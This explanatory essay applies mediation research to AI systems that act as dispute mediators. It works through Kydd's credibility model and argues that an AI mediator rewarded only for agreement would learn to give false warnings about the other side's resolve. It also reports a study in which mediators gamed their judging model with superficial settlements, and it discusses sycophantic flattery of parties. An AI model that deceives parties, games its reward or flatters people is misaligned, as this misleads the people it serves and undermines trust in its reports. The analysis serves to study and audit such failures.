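# What mediation research predicts about AI systems acting as third-party facilitators

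## What mediators do and why bargaining fails without them

In mediation, a third party helps people in conflict reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. Couples use it in divorces, companies in contract disputes, unions and employers in pay talks, and governments in wars. The United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, also defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". Mediation is voluntary, and Bercovitch and Lee explain in *Mediating International Conflicts* (2003) that either side may turn down the mediator or the result.

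Bercovitch and Lee also include impartiality in their definition. The Convention's definition leaves it out, although a court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator hid grounds for doubting their impartiality and a party would not have signed had they known. Leaving it out is better here, because evidence should settle whether a mediator needs to be impartial.

AI systems now do several jobs that are easy to confuse with mediation. An arbitrator hears both sides and issues a decision that they have promised in advance to accept. In *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, the American Arbitration Association (2025) announced an AI arbitrator, with humans overseeing its decisions. An adviser helps only one side. For example, the American Arbitration Association launched a simulator in March 2026 that shows a single party how an arbitrator might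 decide its construction dispute. A delegate bargains on one party's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. Two software agents negotiating a price for their owners are delegates, and there is no mediator unless a third system sits between them.

Mediation can come close to arbitration. *AI Mediation*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor of the lease would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept the answer sealed, and got both sides to agree to accept it unseen if talks failed. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. The sealed figure was $275,000. If it had taken effect, the process would have been arbitration, with ChatGPT setting the amount. Instead, the figure only changed what would happen if talks failed, which was apparently enough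 to get the parties bargaining again.

### Why parties miss deals that both would prefer

It is not obvious why anyone needs a mediator. Suppose a baker is selling a used oven to a café owner. A dealer will pay the baker $6,000, so the baker will accept no less. The café owner can get a similar oven elsewhere for $9,000, so will pay no more. These limits are their reservation values, the worst deal each would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if the talks end without agreement (an impasse), they lose a combined gain of $3,000.

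The political scientist James Fearon found the same structure in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagines two sides disputing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose the stake is 1, side A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither side is averse to risk, A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B would rather concede any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> than fight. The range between these limits has width *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. The result requires stakes that can be divided and parties who do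 not enjoy gambling, and risk aversion widens the range. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, so we need to explain why parties ever go to court or to war instead of settling.

One reason bargaining fails is private information about resolve, which is how willing a party is to accept the consequences of no agreement. In the oven example, suppose the baker doesn't know the café owner's limit. It is $9,000 if the café has no good alternative and $7,000 if it has found a cheaper oven, and the baker thinks the two are equally likely. The baker names one final price. Asking $7,000 guarantees a sale and a gain of $1,000 over the dealer's offer. Asking $8,900 brings a sale only half the time, but the gain is then $2,900, or $1,450 on average. So the baker asks $8,900, and half the time a sale that would have benefited both falls through, even though neither has made a mistake.

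The baker can't reliably learn the café owner's limit by asking, because an owner with a $9,000 limit would save $1,900 by convincing the baker that it was $7,000. The owner's claim is cheap talk, meaning that anyone can make it and it binds no one, so the baker has no reason to believe it. The core of Fearon's argument is that ignorance alone cannot explain why people who can talk to each other fail to reach a bargain. The explanation must be whatever stops them from telling the truth. A mediator faces the same problem, because the café owner has the same motive to misstate the limit in a caucus, a private conversation with the mediator, if the mediator may then use that information to help set the price.

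Disagreement about who would win can also make bargaining fail. If both sides in the $100 dispute feel certain of victory, each holds out for $80. No split can satisfy both once each side puts its own chances above 70 percent. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* report that clients consult AI on their own and come away with unrealistic expectations of their claims. These are impressions, and the lawyers may be biased because the same clients have started to second-guess their advice, but the mechanism they describe is the one the model predicts.

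Bargains also fail when one side expects the other to break its promise, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose the café owner offers $4,000 now and $4,000 in six months. The total is well inside the range, but both of them know that once the café has the oven, collecting the second payment would cost the baker $4,500 in legal fees. The baker therefore expects to receive only $4,000 and sells to the dealer for $6,000. Neither side is hiding anything, so better information would not help. Powell (2006) traces the commitment problems behind wars to large, rapid shifts in power. Delivering the oven causes a similar shift on a small scale, because the café owner's bargaining position improves as soon as the oven leaves the bakery.

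A third party who can hold the money or punish a default helps when the parties doubt each other's promises. In *International Mediation* (1985), Zartman and Touval observe that warring parties sometimes accept a mediator partly because they expect it to guarantee the agreement. Broken promises should be a smaller obstacle for commercial parties than for governments at war, because commercial parties have courts and the UN Convention obliges its member states to enforce cross-border commercial settlements. An AI mediator that can only exchange messages therefore seems to have little to offer against this problem unless a court, a platform or an escrow account backs the deal. This is an inference from the theory, without experimental evidence.

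Finally, the parties may fail to find a trade. Suppose the baker and the café owner have agreed on $7,500, with delivery in a month. Each is $1,500 better off than with no deal. Delivery this week would be worth another $800 to the café and would cost the baker $200. If they bring delivery forward and add $500 to the price, each gains a further $300. A change like this, which leaves at least one party better off and neither worse off, is a Pareto improvement. The integrative potential of a negotiation is the total gain available from trading issues that the parties value differently, here $600. Missing such a trade can also prevent a deal. If the café would pay at most $5,800 for delivery in a month and the baker would accept no less than $6,000, no price would suit both. With delivery this week, the café would pay up to $6,600 and the baker would accept as little as $6,200, so they could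 agree on a price.

Diplomats look for the same kind of exchange. When Algeria mediated between Iran and Iraq in 1975, Iran stopped supporting Kurdish separatists in Iraq, and Iraq accepted the boundary Iran wanted in the Shatt al-Arab waterway. Zartman and Touval think widening the agenda this way is often the key to a mediator's success.

Fearon's list leaves out missed trades, since fully rational parties who knew each other's priorities would find them without help. Sometimes the cause is still private information, because a café owner who admits that early delivery is worth $800 invites the baker to charge that much. At other times, neither of them has thought about the delivery date. An AI system that is good at generating options could presumably solve this second problem without anyone having to trust it with a secret.

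### Three styles of mediation

Zartman and Touval sort what mediators do into three roles, which later research turned into styles. In facilitation, the mediator helps the parties communicate by making the first contact, carrying messages, and delivering a concession that one side could not offer directly without looking weak. In formulation, the mediator proposes terms. In the oven example, a facilitator would pass the offers back and forth, and a formulator would suggest trading early delivery for $500.

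The remaining style changes what the parties get from agreeing or refusing. Zartman and Touval call a mediator who works this way a "manipulator", and *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) calls the style "manipulation". For example, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers, and the Organization of American States and a development bank told quarrelling Latin American governments that they would get no development funds until they settled. In ordinary English, and in research on AI, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often covertly. Mediators mostly use threats and rewards openly, and the parties know what they stand to gain or lose, so "pressure" is a better word for this style. "Manipulation" can then refer to covert influence, which a mediator could practise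 in any style, including facilitation. A mediator's leverage is whatever lets it apply pressure.

Studies classify mediation strategies differently. Bercovitch and Lee divide them into communication, procedural and directive strategies. Procedural strategies cover matters such as the meeting place, the agenda and the pace of talks. Directive strategies include suggesting terms (formulation) as well as promising resources and threatening to withdraw. So their finding that directive strategies work better than others cannot show whether formulation or pressure was responsible. The distinction matters for AI because a language model can propose terms in seconds, but it has no aid to withhold unless somebody gives it control over something the parties want.

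### Where the evidence on human mediators comes from

Much of the statistical evidence comes from datasets of international crises and civil wars. Bercovitch and Lee use a dataset of 295 international conflicts between 1945 and 1995, with 1,583 mediation attempts across 171 of them. Researchers coded the attempts from news sources, and the study counts both ceasefires and full settlements as successes. Beardsley and colleagues use a dataset of crises from 1918 to 2001 and measure formal agreement separately from the later reduction of tension. All such data share the weakness that mediators are not assigned at random. Mediators choose which conflicts to enter and parties choose whom to accept, so a style may look effective because mediators reserve it for certain kinds of dispute.

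Case studies show more of the process but are skewed toward success. Zartman and Touval draw on eight, within a wider body of historical work on mediation that succeeded. Court and workplace mediation provides many more disputes, with lower stakes, and where a court assigns cases to mediation at random, researchers can compare them much more cleanly with unmediated cases. Laboratory experiments let the researcher control who gets a mediator and of which style, but the disputes are artificial. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combines historical crisis data with experiments on human subjects. Formal models such as Fearon's derive what parties would do under stated assumptions. They are the easiest to apply to AI, since the arithmetic in the oven example doesn't depend on the mediator being human, but they are only as reliable as their assumptions about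 the parties.

### AI in mediation practice in 2026

Professional bodies mostly present AI as an assistant to a human mediator. In August 2026 the Singapore Mediation Centre (SMC) published *Prompt Engineering for Mediators*, a guide to using generative AI before, during and after a session. It recommends AI for summarising the parties' statements, drafting neutral lists of issues, rewording hostile remarks and brainstorming settlement options. It leaves reading the parties' reactions, managing an impasse and judging fairness to the human. It allows mediators to enter material from a caucus into an AI tool only under an audited enterprise arrangement and with the party's consent. SMC says generative AI "cannot mediate", partly because software cannot owe anyone a duty of confidentiality or good faith, and partly because AI cannot capture nuance, trust or the dynamics between parties. The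 second reason is a claim about ability that experiments can test, but the guide offers no evidence for it.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room*, from June 2026, describes a mediator using AI as an assistant in a dispute over three related highway contracts. The case had produced more than 60,000 pages of documents, and talks had been stuck for over a year. The mediator used AI to find where the two sides' accounts overlapped and where their positions were closer than their rhetoric suggested, then drew up no more than ten questions for each side. Each side could amend the questions before answering them in writing. A claim of more than $34 million settled for $20 million after two days of mediation. This is one success story, reported by an organisation that provides mediation services, and the exchange of written answers may have contributed as much to the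 settlement as the software did.

Companies are also building AI into online dispute handling. On December 4, 2026, Resolution.inc, a Denver company, announced a platform on which businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes by agreement or mediation. Courts have moved more cautiously. *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (Jason Ward, CBA National Magazine, 2026) urges Canadian courts to host AI-assisted family mediation and argues that almost everything needed already exists except the will to do it. For now, most evidence on AI systems that mediate by themselves comes from experiments.

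Someone who builds, adopts or judges such a system has these choices to make:

- whose side the mediator may be on, if anyone's
- what the parties may tell it in private, and what would make them tell it the truth
- whether it should look for a better deal after the parties have signed one
- what it should say while the dispute is going on
- how hard it may push, and with what leverage
- where its persuasion becomes manipulation
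- how it should draft common ground for a whole group
- what has to change when the parties are themselves software agents
- how to tell whether the mediation worked

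## Deciding whose side the mediator is on

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that without a settlement Britain would fight and the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The mediation failed, and Britain went to war with US support.

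In June 1999 a similar warning seems to have worked. NATO had been bombing Serbia for three months over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to meet the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. According to a Russian source, the Russians told him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's latest proposals.

In *Which Side Are You On?*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) traces the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig admitted to sympathising with Britain. A mediator who wanted Argentina to withdraw would have said that Britain was ready to fight whether or not it was, so Galtieri learned nothing from hearing it. Russia leaned towards Serbia and had no reason to talk Milosevic into a needless concession, so he had reason to believe its warning. More surprisingly, Kydd argues that mediators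 who favour neither side have the same credibility problem as Haig if all they want is to prevent a war. They too will say that the opponent is ready to fight, true or not, because the warning brings a concession and the concession makes peace more likely.

Two cases can't establish this. Three months of bombing may have influenced Milosevic more than anything a Russian envoy said. Kydd also cites a historian of the air war who doubts that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the invasion threat mattered. The argument rests mainly on a formal model and on statistical tests that the next section examines.

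### How a warning changes the offer

In the model, two parties divide something worth 1. The listener, who receives the mediator's advice, holds 0.6 of it and makes one offer, and the opponent either accepts it or fights. The listener would win a fight with probability 0.4, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.3, so its expected payoff from a fight is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

The listener doesn't know the opponent's cost of fighting, only that it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4. The opponent has 0.4 under the status quo, and a fight is worth 0.6 minus this cost to them, so they would rather fight if their cost is below 0.2. An opponent with a cost below 0.2 is "strong", and one with a higher cost is "weak". The two types are equally likely.

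The mediator has a private hint about whether the opponent is weak or strong, and the hint is wrong 40 percent of the time. Kydd says little about where the hint comes from, mentioning only research, third parties and intelligence services. It can't simply be the opponent's word, because the mediator has no more reason than the listener to believe that. The mediator then tells the listener that the opponent is "weak" or "strong", and may lie.

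Suppose the listener believes what it hears. After "weak", there is still a 40 percent chance that the opponent is strong. If the listener tries to keep a share *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, every opponent with a cost below *x* − 0.4 will fight, and the chance of facing one is 0.4 × (*x* − 0.4)/0.2, or 2(*x* − 0.4). The listener's expected payoff is

*x*[1 − 2(*x* − 0.4)] + 0.1 × 2(*x* − 0.4),

which peaks at *x* = 0.50. After "strong", the chance of a strong opponent is 60 percent, the 2s outside the inner brackets become 3s, and the best share to keep falls to about 0.417. A listener with no advice keeps 0.45. The table gives the risk of conflict that follows from each choice.

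| What the listener hears and believes | Share it keeps | Risk of conflict if the hint was "weak" | Risk of conflict if the hint was "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 10% | 15% |
| "Strong" | 0.417 | 3.3% | 5% |

Saying "strong" makes conflict less likely, whatever the hint was. A mediator whose hint was "weak" can report it and accept a 20 percent risk of conflict, or lie and cut the risk to about 3.3 percent. A mediator that cares only about avoiding conflict will lie. But a listener who knows this will ignore even its true warnings and keep 0.45 whatever it says, so the risk never falls to 3.3 percent.

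In this example, even an honest, trusted mediator doesn't lower the risk of conflict, although Kydd presents lower risk as the effect of mediation in the model. The two hints are equally common, so the risk with honest reports is the average of 20 and 5 percent, or 12.5 percent, the same as without a mediator. The reports lead the listener to take more risk against opponents who look weak and less against those who look strong. These changes cancel out exactly whenever the listener's best offer is a partial concession in all three rows of the table. The advice still raises the listener's expected payoff slightly, from 0.406 to 0.410.

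### How much bias honesty requires

Kydd gives the mediator preferences to find which mediators would tell the truth. If the parties agree, the mediator gets *b* times the share the listener keeps, where *b* is the mediator's bias. If they fight, it gets *b* times the listener's chance of winning, minus 0.3. When *b* is 0, the mediator doesn't care who gets what. When *b* is 1, it has exactly the listener's preferences, since the listener also loses 0.3 by fighting.

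If a mediator whose hint was "weak" says so, the listener keeps 0.50 with probability 0.8 and there is a fight otherwise, so the mediator's expected payoff is 0.48*b* − 0.06. If it says "strong" instead, its expected payoff is about 0.416*b* − 0.01. The mediator therefore does better by telling the truth only if *b* is above 0.783. An unbiased mediator (*b* = 0) lies, because it expects −0.01 from lying and −0.06 from telling the truth.

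Now suppose the hint was "strong". Saying so is worth about 0.416*b* − 0.015 to the mediator, and pretending that the opponent is weak is worth 0.47*b* − 0.09, so the mediator does better by being honest as long as *b* is below 1.385. A mediator with a higher *b*, who would be "more royalist than the king" in Kydd's phrase, wants the listener to hold out even when the listener, with the same information, would prefer to concede.

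So the listener can trust both reports only if the bias lies between about 0.78 and 1.38. The appendix to the paper gives general formulas, and they agree. In the case that covers this example, the limits are

*c*<sub>M</sub> / (*c*<sub>1</sub> ± *d*), where *d* = ½ × [(1 − *e*)/*e* − *e*/(1 − *e*)] × (*p* + *k* − *s*).

Here *c*<sub>M</sub> is the mediator's cost of conflict, *c*<sub>1</sub> is the listener's, *e* is the error rate of the hint, *p* is the listener's chance of winning, *s* is the listener's current share and *k* is the opponent's highest possible cost. With the numbers above, *d* is 0.083, and the limits are 0.3/0.383 and 0.3/0.217. These formulas apply when *k* is between 0.35 and 0.533, and here *k* is 0.4.

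Both limits rise in proportion to *c*<sub>M</sub>, the mediator's own stake in avoiding conflict. If that stake doubles to 0.6, the mediator is honest only if its bias is between about 1.57 and 2.77, so a mediator that values the terms exactly as the listener does (*b* = 1) starts to lie. A mediator can be on your side about the terms and still mislead you if it wants an agreement much more than you do.

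### An AI mediator rewarded for agreements

Applying the model to AI is an inference, because none of the experiments in this section tests whether people believe an AI mediator's warnings about the other side. For software, "lying" here means giving a warning that its own evidence doesn't support, regardless of intention.

An AI mediator that is rewarded only for reaching agreement, whatever the terms, is Kydd's unbiased mediator, with *b* equal to 0 and a cost of conflict equal to the reward it misses when the parties don't agree. Suppose its developer trains it by trial and error, and the sentence "they will walk away unless you move" tends to come before a concession and a deal. Training will then make the mediator say it more often, even in disputes where it is false, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

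Developers do train mediators in roughly this way. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for legal disputes from 972 published Chinese cases. They first trained it to choose the strategies that mediators had used in those cases. It then practised on simulated parties, and was rewarded according to whether a language model judged that the dispute had got worse, stayed the same, improved or been resolved. This second stage raised the share of disputes resolved from 77 to 91 percent. But Wei and colleagues also reported "Short-cut Resolution", in which mediators exploited the judging model by closing a case on a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. Although this is a different fault from lying about resolve, it shows an AI mediator learning to produce whatever counts as agreement, as the argument assumes. The simulated parties also started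 each case afresh, so they could not learn that a mediator was unreliable.

A mediator whose lies are believed can raise the agreement rate. Suppose the mediator in the example always says "strong" and the listener always believes it. The risk of conflict falls from 12.5 percent to about 4.2 percent, so the agreement rate rises from 87.5 percent to about 95.8 percent. An honest mediator, as shown above, would leave the rate at 87.5 percent. A developer who compared the two versions by agreement rate would choose the one that lies, even though the listener would be slightly worse off than with no mediator, with an expected payoff of 0.403 instead of 0.406.

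A mediator that is better at reading people would not solve the problem. If the hint is wrong only 30 percent of the time, the listener reacts more strongly to what it hears, keeping about 0.58 after "weak" and making the full concession after "strong". For a mediator whose hint was "weak", lying now cuts the risk of conflict from 27.5 percent to zero. The bias a mediator needs to be honest falls to about 0.62, but an unbiased mediator gains more from lying than before.

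Rewarding AI mediators for more than agreement might help. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work on AI facilitators treats immediate agreement as the main measure of success. Their own system also learns from participants' reports of how the conversation felt. In their live trial, participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction than those in groups whose facilitator followed expert-written instructions. But a good experience is a weak safeguard here, because a party that concedes too much because of a false warning may never find out and can leave the session satisfied.

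Payment can create the same incentive as training. Minute Mediator's *Understanding the Digital Mediation Process* describes an online service that charges a $99 session fee and another $1,000 if the case settles for more than $15,000. The page does not describe the service as AI, and the parties bargain by entering figures, so there may be no advice to distort. If a company charged the same fees for a chatbot that told each side how determined the other was, the parties would have good reason to discount what it said.

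### When the prediction applies

Kydd models only advice about resolve. Human mediators do much else, as Kydd acknowledges, but most at some point warn a party that talks will fail without a concession. AI mediators may rely less on such warnings. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment in which they suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did, and a party can judge a proposed trade without trusting whoever proposed it. A mediator can also avoid the credibility problem by not discussing the parties' strength. The American Arbitration Association's AI mediator, Adri, begins with a private chat with each party. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that at this stage Adri looks for common ground and does not estimate how the case would turn out in court.

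The listener must also know what the mediator wants. Galtieri knew roughly where Haig stood. Someone in a dispute with a landlord probably has no idea what a chatbot's developer rewarded, and may take its even tone as evidence that it has no preference about the outcome. The model would then be right about the mediator's incentive to lie but wrong, at least for a while, that the listener would disbelieve it. This is arguably worse for the listener than if the model were right about both. The later section on manipulation covers the ethics of deceiving a party.

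The source of the mediator's information matters too. Salamanca (2023) argues in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* that it makes little sense to treat this information as given. Haig presumably learned of Britain's resolve from the British, who had reason to convince him of it. The objection is fair, and it applies strongly to an AI mediator whose only information is what the parties type. It applies less to a mediator on a large platform. eBay's system could resolve millions of disputes a year, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice*, and an operator with records on that scale could estimate, without asking the seller, how often sellers of a certain kind back down.

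Finally, whether bias helps depends on what the parties are unsure about. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) considers mediators who vouch for the other side's good faith, as when a buyer wonders whether a seller will deliver. Each party can cooperate or cheat, and the mediator has some evidence about who is trustworthy. In a single encounter, the parties can believe only a mediator that would rather see no deal than see either of them cheated. A biased mediator isn't credible because it doesn't mind if its favourite cheats. Nor is a mediator that cares only about getting the parties to cooperate, because it would vouch for anyone. So bias towards the listener makes a mediator more credible when it warns of the other side's resolve, but less credible when it vouches for the other side's trustworthiness. A mediator that wants only agreement lacks credibility in both cases. This last result is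 the more useful one for someone building an AI mediator, because rewarding agreement is easy.

Theorists disagree partly because they define bias differently. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if it is indifferent between the possible settlements. In a similar model, Rauchhaus finds that neutral mediators can be credible, but a neutral mediator in that model prefers an outcome between the two proposed settlements, so it does care about the terms. Smith and Stam find that mediators biased towards one side are not credible, but the mediators in their model don't mind the cost of war. An AI mediator that its developer calls "neutral" could fit any of these descriptions. Whether to believe it depends on how much its training rewarded agreement and how much it rewarded particular terms.

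### A mediator supplied by one party

Suppose an airline offers its customers an AI mediator for refund disputes, and the mediator shares the airline's interest in paying less. If it tells a customer that the airline will fight the claim, the customer, like Galtieri, has little reason to believe it. If it tells the airline that the customer will sue, the airline has reason to listen, because a mediator that shares its interest would not urge a refund without good reason. A mediator supplied by one party should therefore be most useful for getting concessions from that party. Kydd similarly predicts that when biased mediation between states succeeds, the side the mediator favours should give up more than parties usually do with an unbiased mediator.

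This works only if the system weighs the cost of conflict about as heavily as the airline does. In the example, with *b* = 1 and a listener whose own cost of conflict is 0.3, the mediator is honest if it puts the cost of conflict between about 0.22 and 0.38. If it uses a lower value, it reports strong opponents as weak. An airline could easily cause this by rewarding the system for low refunds and ignoring legal fees, and the system would then tell it that angry customers were bluffing. If the value is too high, the system exaggerates the customer's resolve, which might happen if a vendor charges for each settlement.

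A customer might accept such a mediator. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Biased Mediation*, find that parties with a lot of private information accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, and that the mediator can then promote peace as well as an unbiased one. In practice a customer may have no choice. Customers who are bluffing also have a reason to refuse, according to the model in *Which Side Are You On?* A weak opponent can expect an average offer of 0.533 if the listener has an honest mediator and 0.55 if the listener has none, because honest reports tend to reveal that the opponent is weak.

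Only one side needs advice in this model, and Kydd concedes that the mediator looks rather like an adviser. In most disputes both sides are unsure about each other, and a mediator can't favour both over the same money. Kydd mentions a possible exception, where the mediator favours one party on one issue and the other party on another. With software, each side could instead have a separate system aligned with it. The parties would then have two advisers, and might still want a mediator to propose terms.

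### Mediator bias and biased outputs

People who ask whether an AI mediator is biased often mean statistical or cultural bias in the model's outputs, which is an error in judgement and not a preference about who should win. For example, a language model may mistake an assertive writing style for determination, or underrate a claim because the claimant writes in a second language. This kind of bias is easy to confuse with taking sides because professional standards for human mediators define impartiality as freedom from "favoritism, bias or prejudice" (Glesner Fines, 2024, *Biases & Mediation Practice*). *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, a paper on AI in alternative dispute resolution, warns that the technology creates new ways for both biases and power imbalances to enter the process.

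In the model, output bias makes the hint less reliable. If the errors are large enough to make the hint worthless, the listener's best choice is to keep 0.45 regardless of the hint, even if the mediator is honest. Output bias gives neither party a reason to believe the mediator, and usually neither knows which side it favors. Output bias and a bias toward agreement also need different remedies. A developer can test a system on thousands of matched disputes and remove every difference in how it treats dialects or nationalities, but the system will still exaggerate warnings if it was rewarded only for agreement.

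Chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, and parties can mistake this for mediator bias in their favor. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system that prepared parties for negotiation showed excessive affirmation 36.6 percent of the time, until changes to its instructions reduced the figure to 16.8 percent, in line with human mediators. A mediator that flatters both parties in separate conversations might convince each of them that it is on their side. They would then trust its warnings more than its actual aims justify.

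### Whether auditing could make an impartial AI credible

A defender of impartial AI could reply that an AI mediator is easier to audit than a secretary of state. An operator can log everything the AI reads and writes, and an outsider can check the logs, whereas human mediators work largely in private and nobody reviews what they said.

The unbiased mediator in the model's example gains 0.05 by lying, because the lie cuts the risk of a loss of 0.3 by 16.7 percentage points. If the expected penalty for lying is above 0.05, one-sixth of what an agreement is worth to the mediator, the mediator does better by being honest. For an operator that earned $1,000 per settlement, that threshold would be about $167 per lie. If audits caught one lie in twenty, the fine would have to exceed about $3,300. These sums only illustrate the method, because the one-sixth comes from invented parameters. A fine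 on the operator also has no effect on the system's behaviour until the operator changes the system's training or instructions.

The risk of losing its reputation could also deter a mediator from dishonesty. Kydd finds that a mediator with a continuing relationship to the parties has a reason to stay honest, which can outweigh a moderate bias. A customer with one refund dispute has no such relationship with an AI mediator, but the same system may handle many thousands of disputes, and the discovery of a pattern of false warnings in some of them would discredit it in all of them. An AI mediator therefore arguably has more to lose than a human one, provided someone is looking for the pattern.

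A single mistaken warning doesn't show that the mediator was dishonest, because even an honest "strong" in the example is wrong 40 percent of the time. An auditor has to compare what the mediator said with the evidence it had. *PieArena* (2026), which tests language models as negotiators, shows what an automated version might look like. A language model reads the transcript alongside each negotiator's private instructions and flags invented facts and false claims about the negotiator's own limits. However, it counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker presents it as concrete fact. It would probably not flag "My sense is that they're ready to walk away," which is how a mediator would phrase a warning about resolve. An auditor could instead give the same evidence to a fresh copy of the system, ask for the probability that the opponent will walk away, and check whether the mediator's warnings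 to the parties implied a higher one.

A developer might also remove the mediator's incentive to lie. Kydd's unbiased mediator lies because it cares about avoiding conflict, which is a reasonable assumption about anyone who takes up mediation. A developer could try to build an AI mediator with no stake in whether the parties agree, by rewarding it for forecasting the other side's behaviour accurately and leaving agreement out of the reward. The parties would still need a way to verify that it had been trained like this, and buyers who compared products by settlement rate would push developers back towards rewarding agreement. Another approach, discussed in the section after next, is to commit the mediator in advance to a published rule for what it passes on.

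If an AI mediator lost credibility, a survey might miss it. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, people reported about as much trust in the AI as in professional human mediators, but they were preparing to negotiate and did not have to decide whether to act on a warning. How parties act after a warning is better evidence. In the example, listeners who believe the mediator keep 0.417 after hearing "strong", and those who have stopped believing it keep 0.45. As disbelief spread, the agreement rate of a mediator that always said "strong" would fall from 95.8 percent to 87.5 percent, the rate without a mediator.

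An operator could catch the problem earlier by examining the warnings. An honest mediator in the example would say "strong" in half of all disputes. If some listeners ignored that warning and insisted on the status quo, 60 percent of their opponents would fight. If the mediator said "strong" every time, the figure would drop to 50 percent, the same rate as for all opponents. In real disputes, listeners who ignore warnings are unlikely to be typical. An operator would therefore need many cases, or some random variation in which parties receive a warning, before drawing strong conclusions from a gap of that size.

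## Checking the bias argument against the record

If parties believe only mediators who share their interests, biased mediators should settle more conflicts than impartial ones. Political scientists have looked for this pattern in records of wars and border disputes, and their results conflict.

### Evidence that biased mediators do better

Much of the evidence for biased mediators comes from Isak Svensson of Uppsala University, who studies civil wars. A mediator's preferences are hard to observe, so Svensson classifies a state as government-biased or rebel-biased according to which side it has supported in the past. In *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), he reports that government-biased mediators were particularly effective at brokering settlements between 1989 and 2003. Menninga notes in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024) that rebel-biased mediators had no effect on whether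 the parties signed an agreement.

These results support using some biased mediators, but they don't support Kydd's reason for preferring them. If the advantage came from believable warnings, a rebel-biased mediator should help too, by convincing the rebels that the government will fight on. Svensson attributes the advantage to commitment instead. A government that signs an agreement has to recognise the rebels and give them some power, and it fears that they will exploit both. Rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator who is on the government's side.

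Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) compared the contents of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with power sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions for justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they hurry the parties into an agreement with fewer of these provisions. An AI system rewarded only for agreement has the same incentive to hurry, as the short-cut resolutions in Wei and colleagues' experiment showed.

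The kinds of provisions in an agreement depend on whom the mediator favours. Compared with neutral mediators, rebel-biased ones tend to produce political power sharing and third-party guarantees. Government-biased ones are more likely to produce amnesties for the government's side and territorial power sharing. Kydd predicted that the favoured side would give up more than usual. Territorial power sharing fits that prediction because it is a government concession, but an amnesty doesn't, because it protects the side the mediator favours. An amnesty can also let people who committed abuses go free, so an agreement with more provisions isn't necessarily better.

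Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) supports the case for biased mediators using a different measure, a composite centred on trade. According to *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, Savun found that close ties made a mediator more credible and more successful. Savun also separates absolute bias, a leaning towards one side regardless of the mediator's relationship with the other, from relative bias, which compares the two relationships. A country that trades heavily with both sides could have absolute bias without relative bias. Savun considers relative bias more important for the outcome.

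### Evidence for impartial mediators

In *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, Rauchhaus (2006) used a formal model and statistical tests. Contrary to the bias argument, both indicate that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones, although the model predicts that biased mediators will also be effective. Rauchhaus agrees with Kydd that mediators help mainly by supplying information about what each side would accept. In the data, mediation aimed at supplying this information also did better than other kinds of outside intervention, including coercion.

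Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, also considers biased mediators relatively ineffective, but supports this with qualitative evidence that Beber says makes the claim plausible. Beber mainly argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are the least likely to get involved. A country with no stake in a war has little reason to commit money and prestige to ending it, while a country that favours one side has more reason to. If this is right, biased mediators could be common without being effective.

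This obstacle should be much smaller for software. A platform can assign an impartial AI mediator to every dispute, and the system doesn't need a motive to take the case.

### Differences in what the studies measure

A state that has armed one side probably cares more about the terms of a settlement than a disinterested state does, but it may also know the parties better and have more influence over them. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that diplomats who know the combatants well are more effective because combatants have reasons to misrepresent information. If mediators with ties to one side succeed because they are well informed, giving an AI mediator a preference for one party would not reproduce their success.

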